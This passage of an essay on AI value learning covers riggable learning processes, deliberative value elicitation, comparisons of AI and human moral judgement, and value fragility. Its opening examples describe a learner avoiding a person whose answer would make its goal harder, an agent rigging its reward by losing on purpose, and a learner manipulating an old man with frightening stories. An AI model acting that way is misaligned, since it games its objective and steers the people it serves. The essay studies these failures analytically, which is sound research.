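| Unknown, answers independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown, but the parents agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying for value learning. If the agent asks nobody, its goal stays half banker and half doctor, so the money is worth 5 to it, minus 0.1 for the step. Asking would leave it with a goal worth at most 1. A value learner built this way would avoid talking to the old man if it expected him to want something difficult.

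A chess example shows why being unriggable isn't enough. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process counts as unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

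A learning process can be uninfluenceable even if there are no true values for the agent to discover. Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by giving the agent the goal that the process would have produced under some default policy. They compare two instructions about a goal written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever someone writes there in the next hour can write its own goal. An agent told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on gains nothing by writing. In the grid, the mother's answer is correct only because the designers made asking her the default. Designers can therefore stop the learner from influencing how values are constructed without claiming that the values existed beforehand, but they then have to justify the default.

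### Objections, reasons and repeats

Another requirement is that people affected by a result can contest it, but this conflicts with the ban on steering. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. If the old man can veto plans, the system can gain by influencing his vetoes. If the system instead predicts the vetoes he would have made without it, his real vetoes have no effect.

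A compromise would be to fix in advance how he hears about a plan. For example, a carer could read him a plain description of every option, and the system would have to accept his answer. He could then change the result, and the system couldn't choose the wording. It might still influence him through its choice of plans, so this would reduce steering without ruling it out. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines alignment as an ongoing process. On that view, he would need to be able to object again later.

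A third requirement is a record of reasons. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares judges to the annotators who rate AI answers, since both have to apply abstract principles that conflict. It argues that annotators have too much discretion and too little scrutiny, and proposes ways to measure how they implicitly rank the principles. Without such a record, a developer could point to a fair set of principles while the annotators' unstated priorities decided the hard cases.

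Broad agreement on principles can hide the same problem. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of AI guidelines that found convergence on five principles, including fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they mean. Some people think fairness only rules out biased procedures, while others think it also covers who benefits. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that many of these interpretive choices show up only in the answers a system gives once it is in use. Auditors can miss these choices if they check a fixed set of examples that differ from what the system produces, so they would need reasons from the working system as well as from its training.

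Finally, repeating the process should give similar results. Designers could test this by changing the order of the questions, the wording or the interviewer, and counting how often the plan changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, who often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, would fail this test. Passing it proves little, because a learner that sent everyone to a care home would also pass. The requirement also doesn't fit pure procedural justice, since a fair lottery can have a different winner every time. People who ask for repeatable results expect the old man's plan to depend on him, not on chance.

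### The moral graph study

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried out a process of this kind on 500 Americans, whom they recruited to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation. They wanted to turn people's values into an alignment target, meaning a data structure that developers can use to train a model. They set six criteria for it:

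- **Fine-grained:** it gives real guidance about how to behave in a particular situation.
- **Generalisable:** its values carry over to new situations.
- **Scalable:** it yields wiser values as more people take part.
- **Robust:** a resourceful outsider would find it hard to influence.
- **Legitimate:** the people the model affects recognise and endorse the values.
- **Auditable:** people can explore it and see which values shaped an answer.

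Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" by comparing values with each other, not with a set of true values. One value is wiser than another in some context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might, for example, clarify what mattered about the old one or balance it with another concern.

Participants picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or a user asks for a description of the January 6 rioters' weapons. A GPT-4 interviewer asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply, and kept asking until it could write a "values card", which lists what the participant pays attention to in such a choice and cares about for its own sake. Almost all participants (97%) completed a card,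 including people who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

GPT-4 then wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one card's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web pages. It passes support along the arrows, so if people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also benefits from the votes for A over B.

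In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well. After seeing their own value beside a wiser and a less wise one, 89% thought its position was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. The researchers also ran two sessions in the style of Collective Constitutional AI, in which the public votes on written statements to choose a model's principles. The moral graph scored higher on every relevant survey question. The researchers criticise the voting method for producing vague statements such as "The AI should be fun".

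They also looked for signs that experts' values rise in the ranking. In 60 of the abortion conversations, the participant had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in this group was "Informed Autonomy", which climbed the PageRank ranking as votes came in but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. This is weak evidence because it covers one value on one question, though nobody had named the experts beforehand.

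The approval figures are encouraging, but they measure what people thought of the graph, and the researchers had not yet shown whether people would like a model trained on it. The agreement may be partly due to GPT-4, which chose values to pair and wrote stories meant to make each move look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of model bias and say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway participants. They could check this by giving half the participants a story in which the person moves the other way. If majorities called both moves wise, the graph's arrows would reflect GPT-4's stories more than the participants' own judgment.

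Of the requirements above, the study best meets the one for a record, because anyone can trace a winning value back to what individual participants wrote. Participants could edit their own cards and rate a card's final place, but rating is weaker than being able to appeal. *Beyond Preferences: Learning Alignment Principles Grounded in Human Reasons and Values* (2026) continues in a similar direction, seeking principles based on people's reasons as well as their values.

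### When a fair process gives a terrible result

A town could deliberate openly, record every argument, hear every appeal and still vote to drive out a minority. Anyone who judged only the process would have to approve. Gabriel thinks designers may need to build in constraints against oppressive or harmful practices, even where a society widely supports them. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he also asks that AI systems in some public roles promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. His position therefore considers both the process and the result, much like Rawls's account of legislation.

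In the old man's case, judging the outcome and judging the process can give different verdicts. Suppose his carer reads him a neutral list of the options. He thinks about it for a week, gives his reasons, and chooses to stay at home alone. A month later he makes the same choice. The process was sound, but living alone scored 0.2 under the synthesis that gave his worries more weight, below a floor of 0.4. Suppose instead that the learner shows him story after story about pensioners who lay injured on the kitchen floor for days, until he agrees to a daily carer. That option scored at least 0.65 under all three of the original syntheses. Judging by outcome would pass the manipulated choice and fail the free one, and judging by process would do the reverse.

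The procedural verdict seems better here, because he understands the risk and takes it himself. Both results fail under the mixture. He would have a fair choice between the carer and the care home, but whoever set the floor at 0.4 would already have removed the option he wanted. That looks like a reason to set a low floor for risks that people knowingly take for themselves, and a higher one when a town decides what happens to a minority.

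### Tossing a coin

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund doubts that fairness alone can explain why anyone should respect a vote. Tossing a coin between two laws would also be fair, he argues, since it favours nobody. Most people would reject government by coin toss, so they must value voting partly because they expect it to make better decisions than chance. Estlund concludes that a democratic decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that tends to decide well, in a sense acceptable to all reasonable points of view.

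A value learner that chose between the carer and the care home by tossing a coin would fail only one of the requirements above, that of similar results, and only about half the time. Its process would be uninfluenceable, because the learner could not affect the coin, and it would leave a complete record.

One reply is that a coin toss isn't fair when people's claims differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If the claims behind one plan for the town are twice as strong as those behind another, designers could give it twice the chance in a lottery. Estlund's point would still apply, because a weighted lottery would sometimes pick the worse-supported plan even when everyone could see that its arguments were bad.

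A better reply is that the process must respond to people's reasons. If the old man comes to enjoy company more, his plan should include more visits, but a coin flip wouldn't respond to that change. Estlund could answer that favouring more visits is already a judgement about which results are better. That seems correct, and it defeats the view that only the process matters. But nearly everybody would share this modest judgement, and it doesn't require a complete set of true values or a single best plan for his week. Designers could test whether a process responds to his reasons by changing one fact about him at a time and checking that the plan changes sensibly.

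### Who approves the process

Any process needs rules, such as equal votes or open discussion, and the rules contain normative assumptions. Steingrüber and Baum note that some of the people an AI affects might reasonably reject these assumptions. If nobody has justified the process, it can't justify its result, and using a second process to approve the first raises the same problem for the second. They call this the bootstrapping problem, and think supporters of democratic alignment must address it, though they don't consider it a decisive objection.

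Letting people use the process to amend its own rules doesn't end the regress. A rigged process could lead people to endorse it, just as each of Armstrong's ever more compassionate selves approved of the next. Outcome standards have the same problem, since someone has to set the floor and choose the syntheses. The regress is therefore no reason to prefer judging outcomes over judging the process.

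Handing the decision to experts doesn't avoid the problem either. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts could use a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and choosing the option with the highest weighted total. The rule would need its own justification, and if values are constructed, its probabilities are as hard to interpret as the 4% weight on the old man's bad week.

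A more promising reply is that people can be unsure about a great deal and still be fairly sure about a few things. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that one of these is the assumption that coercion needs a justification. It seems equally plausible that people can be fairly sure a learner shouldn't choose whose answers count by which are easiest to satisfy. The regress would then stop at assumptions that hardly anyone rejects. This isn't a proof, but it may be enough to begin with. However, such assumptions may support only a few weak rules. Steingrüber and Baum raise a similar worry about results, which may be reduced to a lowest common denominator too weak to regulate an AI. Adding stronger rules would again risk imposing them on people.

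People need less justification for an AI's values if they can easily avoid that AI. Steingrüber and Baum point out that if several AIs with different values are always available, nobody has to accept the rules of any one of them. They favour safeguards against AI monopolies, along with a mixture of expert judgement and public participation in at least some settings. Having alternatives works well for shopping assistants, but a resident who dislikes an AI's plan for reorganising her town would have to move house to avoid it.

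## The view that a value learner should be measured against human decision-makers

Under a comparative standard, a value learner should do at least as well as human decision-makers facing the same choices. If no AI had reorganised the town, the council would have done it, and the resident would have found its plan just as hard to avoid. Councils, parents, doctors and care managers decide for other people every day without access to anyone's true values. We still tell good carers from bad ones, and we accept that the good ones sometimes get things wrong.

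We know this standard can be met because people already meet it. We can check whether a learner meets it by giving people and the learner the same cases and asking raters to judge the decisions without knowing who made them. The standard also fits the choice organisations usually face, which is whether to let a system do something a person does now. If the old man's plan would otherwise come from a care manager with twenty minutes to read his file, a learner that plans as well as she does leaves him no worse off, at least in the quality of his plan.

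### Whose decisions to match

The learner could be compared with an average member of the public, a trained professional, a panel, the old man himself, or the old man after he has thought it over. It can pass one of these comparisons and fail another.

Suppose raters find 80% of a learner's care plans acceptable. The learner is clearly better than members of the public if they manage 70%, and level with care managers if they manage 80%. Now suppose three care managers vote on each case, choosing between one acceptable plan and one unacceptable plan. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority picks the acceptable plan 89.6% of the time, almost ten points more often than the learner. With five managers, the figure is 94.2%. Real managers share training and habits, so a real panel would gain less. A company that wants its product to pass has an obvious reason to compare it with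 one tired manager. The fairest baseline seems to be whoever would decide if the learner didn't, or a panel if the money spent on the learner could have paid for one.

Measuring a value learner against professionals leaves open which professionals to use. Schuster and Kilov discuss MedEthEx, an early system that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed a definite answer to each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, such a system matches its trainer, and another ethicist could rate it lower for the same verdicts.

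Comparing the learner with the old man himself is a different kind of test, since his choice about his own life counts partly because he made it. The natural measure, how often the learner recommends what he would choose, gives odd results when he is inconsistent. Suppose that each day he would choose the daily carer with 90% probability and the care home with 10%. His answers on two different days would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a learner that always recommended the carer would match him 90% of the time. The learner would predict his choice better than his own last answer does, without having better judgement than he has.

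The old man after reflection may be the most appealing baseline, but he is the hardest to observe. Designers would have to give him a month to think, a visit to the care home and a long talk with his brother, and a different month might have led him to a different conclusion. They could do this for a small sample of people and check whether the learner's plans still look good to them afterwards, but they couldn't do it for every decision. If they predicted the results of reflection instead, they would lose the standard's main advantage, which is that we can see whether the learner meets it.

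### How much people disagree

The people chosen as a baseline may disagree with one another. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who studies the criminal justice system, writes that judges differ widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and that a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this variation noise. Their 2021 book, *Noise*, describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the defendants in 16 hypothetical cases. The judges unanimously agreed to impose a prison term in only three. The average sentence was 7 years, and two judges picked at random would differ by an average of 3.8 years on the same case.

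Organisations can measure noise by having several of their professionals decide the same cases separately, which the three authors call a noise audit. Executives at one insurance company expected any two of their underwriters to set premiums about 10% apart, but the audit found a median difference of 55%. The same person's judgements also vary. Kahneman has reported that when software developers estimated the time for the same task on two different days, their figures differed by 71% on average. These were estimates of time, not moral judgements, but Lichtenstein and Slovic's students were no more consistent about which bet they preferred.

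Noise makes the comparative standard easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a learner gives each defendant the average of the sentences that judges would give him. Its root-mean-square distance from a randomly chosen judge is about 29% smaller than the distance between two randomly chosen judges. So just by averaging their opinions, the learner would agree with judges better than they agree with each other. Consistent sentences would benefit a defendant who would otherwise get four more years because of the courtroom he was sent to, but they don't show that the average sentence is a good one.

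### AI and human moral judgements compared

In most experiments so far, raters have compared written moral judgements. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues used ten short scenarios, some harmful (a man robs a passerby at gunpoint) and some merely improper (a man wears a T-shirt to a funeral). They asked 68 undergraduates why each act was or wasn't wrong and kept the best answer for each scenario. They asked GPT-4 the same questions and kept its first answer to each. After exclusions, 286 American adults compared the ten pairs without knowing that a machine had written half of the answers.

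The raters preferred GPT-4, agreeing with it more often and finding it more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, though not more compassionate. The effect size for overall quality was large by convention (r = 0.64), but r measures how consistently people leaned towards GPT-4, not by how much. On a scale from −10 (always preferring the computer) to +10 (always preferring the student), the median was −1.4. Even on agreement, raters chose GPT-4 only about two more times in ten than they chose the student.

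After Aharoni and colleagues told the raters that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, 80% of them picked out the chatbot's answer more than half the time (r = 0.74). Many said they could tell by word choice and length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, argues that style explains the ratings.

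Results were similar with a stronger baseline. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies by Danica Dillion and colleagues. In one, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5 slightly above those of other participants. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. They rated GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

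Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports another comparison with Appiah, by a team at the Wharton School. University students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online judged both sets of advice, and the team found no significant difference in perceived value. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to relying on crowd workers' judgments, because someone reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time. His objection has less force against the Wharton result, since some of the raters were experts, but it is hard to answer in Dillion's case, where the baseline was an expert and the raters were members of the public.

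The result also depends on which cases are used. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six models with people on five skills, including picking out the morally relevant features of a situation and weighing them. They used 12 published scenarios and 590 raters. Each human answer was the best of four to six, so this baseline too was better than an average person. No model did significantly worse than people on any skill. The team then wrote 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words, and recruited another 586 raters.

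Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 above people at picking out relevant features on the published scenarios, but 0.35 below them on the new ones. These differences are log-odds from the Bradley–Terry model, so raters would prefer Claude's answer to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. On the new scenarios, two other models also scored significantly below people on this skill, while GPT-4o, which had led the first experiment, scored about the same as people.

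The second experiment added answers from professional philosophers, and raters judged them no better than answers from people recruited online. Perhaps philosophers have no special skill at everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the raters couldn't recognise it. On average, nearly three-quarters of raters in both experiments agreed on which answer was better, so they were not choosing at random.

A system can also track average opinion while being wrong about particular cases. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts higher and bad acts lower than people did. A learner with this fault would usually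 rank the old man's options in the right order but exaggerate the differences between them, which matters when it has to weigh a small gain against a small risk.

### Results with newer models

All of these models are old. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, and developers have replaced both several times. Studies of newer models report better results on some skills but also new reasons for doubt.

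Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, retested models on finding moral features buried in irrelevant detail, which several models had failed to do a year earlier. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, added irrelevant stories, details or chat histories, and checked whether eight current models still listed the same moral features. The number of features often changed, but their meaning stayed stable for all eight models. The method needs no human comparison beyond earlier evidence that models do well on clean cases. The team avoided a human baseline partly because of cost and partly because AI-written answers are contaminating online surveys. They cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses may be compromised, so a "human" baseline collected online may be partly written by AI. However, a model that always missed the same feature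 would also pass the stability test.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) compared models with philosophers who had written scoring rubrics, lists of points that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover. Models had earlier scored poorly when they wrote ordinary answers and an automated judge checked those answers against the rubrics. Scored this way on 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 got 71% and GPT-5.4 got 68%. When Zhu and Lazar asked them to write the rubrics themselves, as the philosophers had, they captured 89% and 88% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics.

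This is good evidence that the models know which considerations matter, but weaker evidence that they can choose well. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, captured 86% of the philosophers' points, although its ordinary answers scored only 54%. If a model this weak can nearly match the best on this test, listing considerations is probably not the hard part of deciding for someone.

The most worrying result is that models' moral choices are often inconsistent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of wrongs that broke different moral principles and asked which was worse. They then tested whether each set of choices could come from a single ranking. A model that judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A has no such ranking. By the most lenient test, 36 of 60 sets fitted a single ranking.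 Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that people also change their moral answers with order and framing, although people's choices in a similar test have generally fitted rankings. When the team averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, as it is for most people. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of the model's individual sets of answers. This result matters most for the comparative standard, because a study that compared the average model with the average person would have reported close agreement. The team ran the models with reasoning switched off and read their preferences from the first word of the answer, so models that reason before answering may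 do better.

None of these three studies had blind raters compare a current model's decisions with people's decisions on the same cases. They also tested explanations more than choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models used mature moral language almost uniformly across dilemmas, and that some of them gave justifications that did not match their choices. A value learner should therefore be judged by the week it plans for the old man rather than by how well it explains the plan.

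### Beating judges on one measure

Researchers can use bail decisions to compare an algorithm's choices with a judge's. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and researchers can later check whether the people released came back to court. In 2018, Mullainathan, Jon Kleinberg and others compared an algorithm with judges in New York City, where the law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will not return.

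The records show what happened only to the defendants whom judges released, so nobody knows how those in jail would have behaved. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. The researchers therefore started from the people whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. They compared the algorithm with the judge at the same rate because a judge who jails more people will see fewer missed hearings, however badly she chooses whom to jail. In one simulation the algorithm cut missed hearings by up to 24.7% with no rise in jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no rise in missed hearings.

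This doesn't show that the algorithm decides better, because judges may care about things it does not predict. Imagine that a judge and an algorithm each release 70 of the same 100 defendants. Fourteen of those the judge releases miss their hearings, compared with eleven of those the algorithm releases. But the judge jails two defendants who are the only carer of a young child, and the algorithm jails seven. If jailing a carer is as bad as a missed hearing, the judge has a total of 16 bad results and the algorithm 18. If it is half as bad, the totals are 15 for the judge and 14.5 for the algorithm. The algorithm does better only if jailing a carer is less than 0.6 times as bad as a missed hearing, and we can't tell from records of missed hearings whether it is.

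Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem by checking other outcomes that judges might care about. They found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This makes it much less likely that the judges were pursuing some other good aim, though it can't rule out aims that the records don't cover, such as keeping a carer at home. The judges could also have been pursuing bad aims or predicting badly, and neither would justify their decisions.

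The comparison is harder with a value learner, because it has to work out the aims as well as pursue them. If the learner values the old man's safety and a care manager values his dignity, each will do better than the other on its own measure. Raters who judge the whole plan don't have to choose a single measure, but they apply their own weights, usually without stating them.

### Testing that a learner is no worse

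Suppose designers have chosen a human baseline and raters who call each decision acceptable or unacceptable. They want to show that the learner's rate of acceptable decisions is no more than some margin, say 5 percentage points, below the human rate. They estimate the gap, calculate a range around it that allows for chance, and pass the learner only if it would be less than 5 points below the human rate even at the pessimistic end of that range. Failing to find a difference is not enough, since a very small study would rarely detect one.

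Two kinds of error matter. The designers might accept a 2.5% chance of passing a learner that is really 5 points worse, and want an 80% chance of passing one that is really as good as people. If people's decisions are acceptable at a rate p and the learner's at a rate q, the number of judged decisions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (m + q − p)²

where m is the margin, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for those two error rates. With p and q both 80% and a margin of 5 points, n is about 1,000 per group. With 1,000 decisions per group, the estimated gap has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the learner passes only if raters find it no more than about 1.5 points worse than people.

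| Acceptable decisions, people | Acceptable decisions, learner | Margin | Judged decisions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 5 points | 1,005 |
| 80% | 78% | 5 points | 2,892 |
| 80% | 83% | 5 points | 370 |
| 80% | 80% | 2.5 points | 4,019 |
| 95% | 95% | 5 points | 299 |

A learner that is slightly better than people needs far fewer cases to show that it isn't worse. The last row requires few cases, but its test is weak. A margin of 5 points would let the learner make twice as many unacceptable decisions as people where people make them 5% of the time, but only a quarter more where people make them 20% of the time.

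The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, which is unlikely when there is noise between people. If 20 care managers each decide 50 of the human cases and differ moderately in how good they are (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), their 1,000 decisions carry only as much information as 290 independent ones. Having more managers decide fewer cases each would reduce this loss. Giving the managers and the learner the same cases reduces the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, about 500 cases are enough.

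Careless raters are a particular danger in this test because they make it easier to pass. In most studies they make an effect harder to find, so researchers have every reason to weed them out. If 40% of verdicts are no better than coin tosses, a learner that is 8 points worse than people will look only 4.8 points worse, and a large enough study would pass it. Given the estimates of contaminated survey responses, designers should include some plainly bad decisions and check that the raters reject them.

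### When matching people is not enough

The main objection to this approach is that human-level judgement may be good enough for humans but not for a system that has more power and runs as many copies. The rate of acceptable decisions is also a poor measure of the risk of disaster. If a learner makes 1,000 decisions without a disaster, the designers can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about 3 in 1,000. That might be tolerable for a care manager who makes a few hundred decisions a year, but a learner that makes a million could cause about 3,000 disasters and still be consistent with its test result.

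The consistency that made the learner fairer than 208 disagreeing judges also means that its copies make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose 1,000 care managers each have an independent 2% chance of mishandling a heatwave. About 20 homes will be in trouble, and almost never more than 40. If one learner runs all 1,000 homes and has the same 2% chance of failure, the average is still 20 homes, but 98% of the time no home fails and 2% of the time they all do, leaving no well-run home to lend staff or notice the difference. A test that scores one home at a time gives the same result in both cases.

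Defenders of the comparative standard can answer part of this by comparing whole arrangements rather than single decisions. The human arrangement includes colleagues who object, courts that hear appeals and managers who work limited hours. The AI arrangement includes whatever checks its designers add. In their worst year in fifty, the thousand independent managers do far better than the single learner, so the learner would fail a comparative standard that used this measure. Designers could also set an absolute limit on how bad outcomes may be, since doing no worse than people is not good enough where people do terribly.

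A value learner can't be measured against human decision-makers on decisions that no human has ever had to make. Judges have sentenced defendants for centuries, but nobody has a record of choosing among billions of possible futures, and the people who came closest to having that kind of power are a poor baseline.

Steiner has considered the most direct way to reach the human standard, which is to build an AI that imitates human thinking, not just human actions, and does it faster and for longer. He doubts it would be easy to build, but thinks it would handle Goodhart's law fairly well. It would cover a broad range of human preferences, give people some say in how it interprets those preferences, and use something like human judgement to avoid extremes. He expects it to avoid obviously bad outcomes better than people do, but calls this "not a ringing endorsement".

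Steiner's main worry is that designers would have to choose between keeping the system human-like and making it competitive with other AI systems. A system made of parts that reason like people might stop reflecting those people's values once it was fast and large enough. The designers also have to decide what makes one piece of reasoning better than another, which Steiner thinks depends on people's meta-preferences. If a learner thinks about the old man's week for an hour longer than his care manager does, it can still be compared with her. If it thinks for the equivalent of a thousand years and proposes something she would never have considered, her own plan is not much help in judging the proposal.

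## The case that small errors in values are ruinous

All of these standards allow a value learner to be somewhat wrong. A synthesis can be adequate without being ideal, and a learner can match a care manager who sometimes makes mistakes. But a powerful system that optimises for nearly the right values might produce a nearly worthless future, a claim researchers call value fragility. If so, any standard of "good enough" would have to require values that are almost exactly right.

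### Losing one part of human value

In 2009, Yudkowsky made the best-known case that human values are fragile. He argued that unless they shape the future in detail, it will contain almost nothing of worth. In each of his examples, a powerful mind has nearly all of human value but lacks one part.

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that lacks boredom, the dislike of repetition. It finds the experience that is best by its other values and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It feels as if it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these. A third wants everything that people want except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

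Yudkowsky argues that a clever AI would not acquire boredom by itself. A system that tries new things only to find better options will explore for a while and then spend most of its time on the best one it has found. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give people. An AI without it wouldn't notice that anything was missing, because it would judge its own values by those same values. Once nobody with the lost value had any influence, nobody able to restore it would try.

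Yudkowsky thinks some omissions are fatal, but not that all are. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three qualities, and losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value. Yudkowsky adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, we might even want to be its friends. Meeting that standard would take less than a perfect copy of human values.

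The examples are good evidence that a description of human values could be nearly complete and still useless. They are weaker evidence about small errors, since indifference to whether anyone is conscious would not ordinarily be called a small error. Yudkowsky addresses small errors more directly. He claims that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly. This is an intuition rather than a result, and Carlsmith asks whether anyone can give a formal argument for it.

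### What counts as slightly different

Carlsmith defines value fragility more exactly, as the claim that for any two value systems that differ at least slightly, a future optimised intensely for one would be quite low in value according to the other. The definition covers two people as well as a person and an AI. It also applies in both directions, so an AI with slightly different values might find a future run by humans as worthless as humans would find one run by the AI.

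He separates this from the question of whether similar people would reach the same values after reflection. Perhaps nearly everyone would, but any remaining difference would matter enormously. Or perhaps people's values would still differ, but by amounts that hardly matter. If their values would still differ and small differences matter, each of us should expect little from a future optimised for our neighbour's values.

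The definition depends on the word "intensely". Similar value systems mostly recommend similar things when the options are ordinary, and Carlsmith thinks some extremity is needed before their recommendations diverge. A very wide search may end so far from the familiar that A's best future is worth no more to B, on average, than a universe picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't think we can use this argument or Yudkowsky's examples to work out when to expect fragility. There are also easy exceptions. For example, someone who wants at least one paperclip will be content with a future that contains as many as possible.

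"Slightly" is just as important, because whether human values are fragile depends on how we measure the distance between two sets of values. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a correct description of values, which is essentially a one-bit change but leads to the worst possible outcome. The same essay points out that small changes usually have small effects. The minus sign is a small change only if we count symbols, since it alters the score of nearly every outcome. The formal results use different measures of distance, and their answers differ accordingly.

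### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model Yudkowsky's kind of error in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the world has several attributes, such as safety and company, and people want more of each. Because resources are limited, more of one can require less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The system optimises a proxy for the true utility function. This proxy rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest.

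Suppose the old man's carer has 16 hours a week, s for safety and c for company. Let the true value of a week be √s + √c, so that the first hours of each matter most. The system maximizes a proxy, √s, which omits company. At the start he gets 4 hours of safety and 12 of company, for a value of 5.46. As the system moves hours to safety, his week improves at first, reaching 5.66 at 8 hours each. After that it gets worse, but the system continues until he has 16 hours of safety and no company, for a value of 4.

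Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If a proxy is continuous and strictly increases with the attributes it includes, and optimisation settles on a final state, then every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If the old man still had an hour of company, the system could raise its score by spending that hour on safety, so the state would not be final. He loses the company even if the proxy doesn't penalise it, as long as the system can use the hours for something the proxy rewards.

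The harm depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. If a rule guaranteed him 4 hours of company, the system would stop at 12 hours of safety and 4 of company, and his week would be worth 5.46, the same as before the system changed anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further assumptions, for any level of utility, optimisation ends below it if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough.

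### Including everything in the wrong proportions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) also studies when maximising a proxy is harmful, and suggests that the answer poses problems for applying decision theory. He finds the earlier model insightful but thinks it considers too few kinds of proxy. A proxy might include every attribute and still be simpler than the true function. If the system optimised 2√s + √c, for example, it would give safety too much weight but would still give the old man 3.2 hours of company. His week would be worth 5.37, close to the best possible 5.66.

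Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, researchers train an agent so that its value function g is guaranteed to resemble the human value function f in some way, then let the agent optimise the world. Any g that meets the guarantee counts as a proxy. Cross and colleagues ask when a disastrous g could meet the guarantee.

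They define an optimiser as a rule that takes a target function, a starting probability for every state of the world, and a number k for the agent's power, and returns new probabilities. It has to satisfy four conditions:

1. When k is 0, the probabilities stay as they were.
2. The average score by the target never falls as k rises.
3. As k grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states whose scores are close to the highest possible.
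4. The average score approaches that highest possible score.

The results cover only functions with an upper and lower limit, and for these the last two conditions are equivalent. A simple example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by exp(k × its score) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

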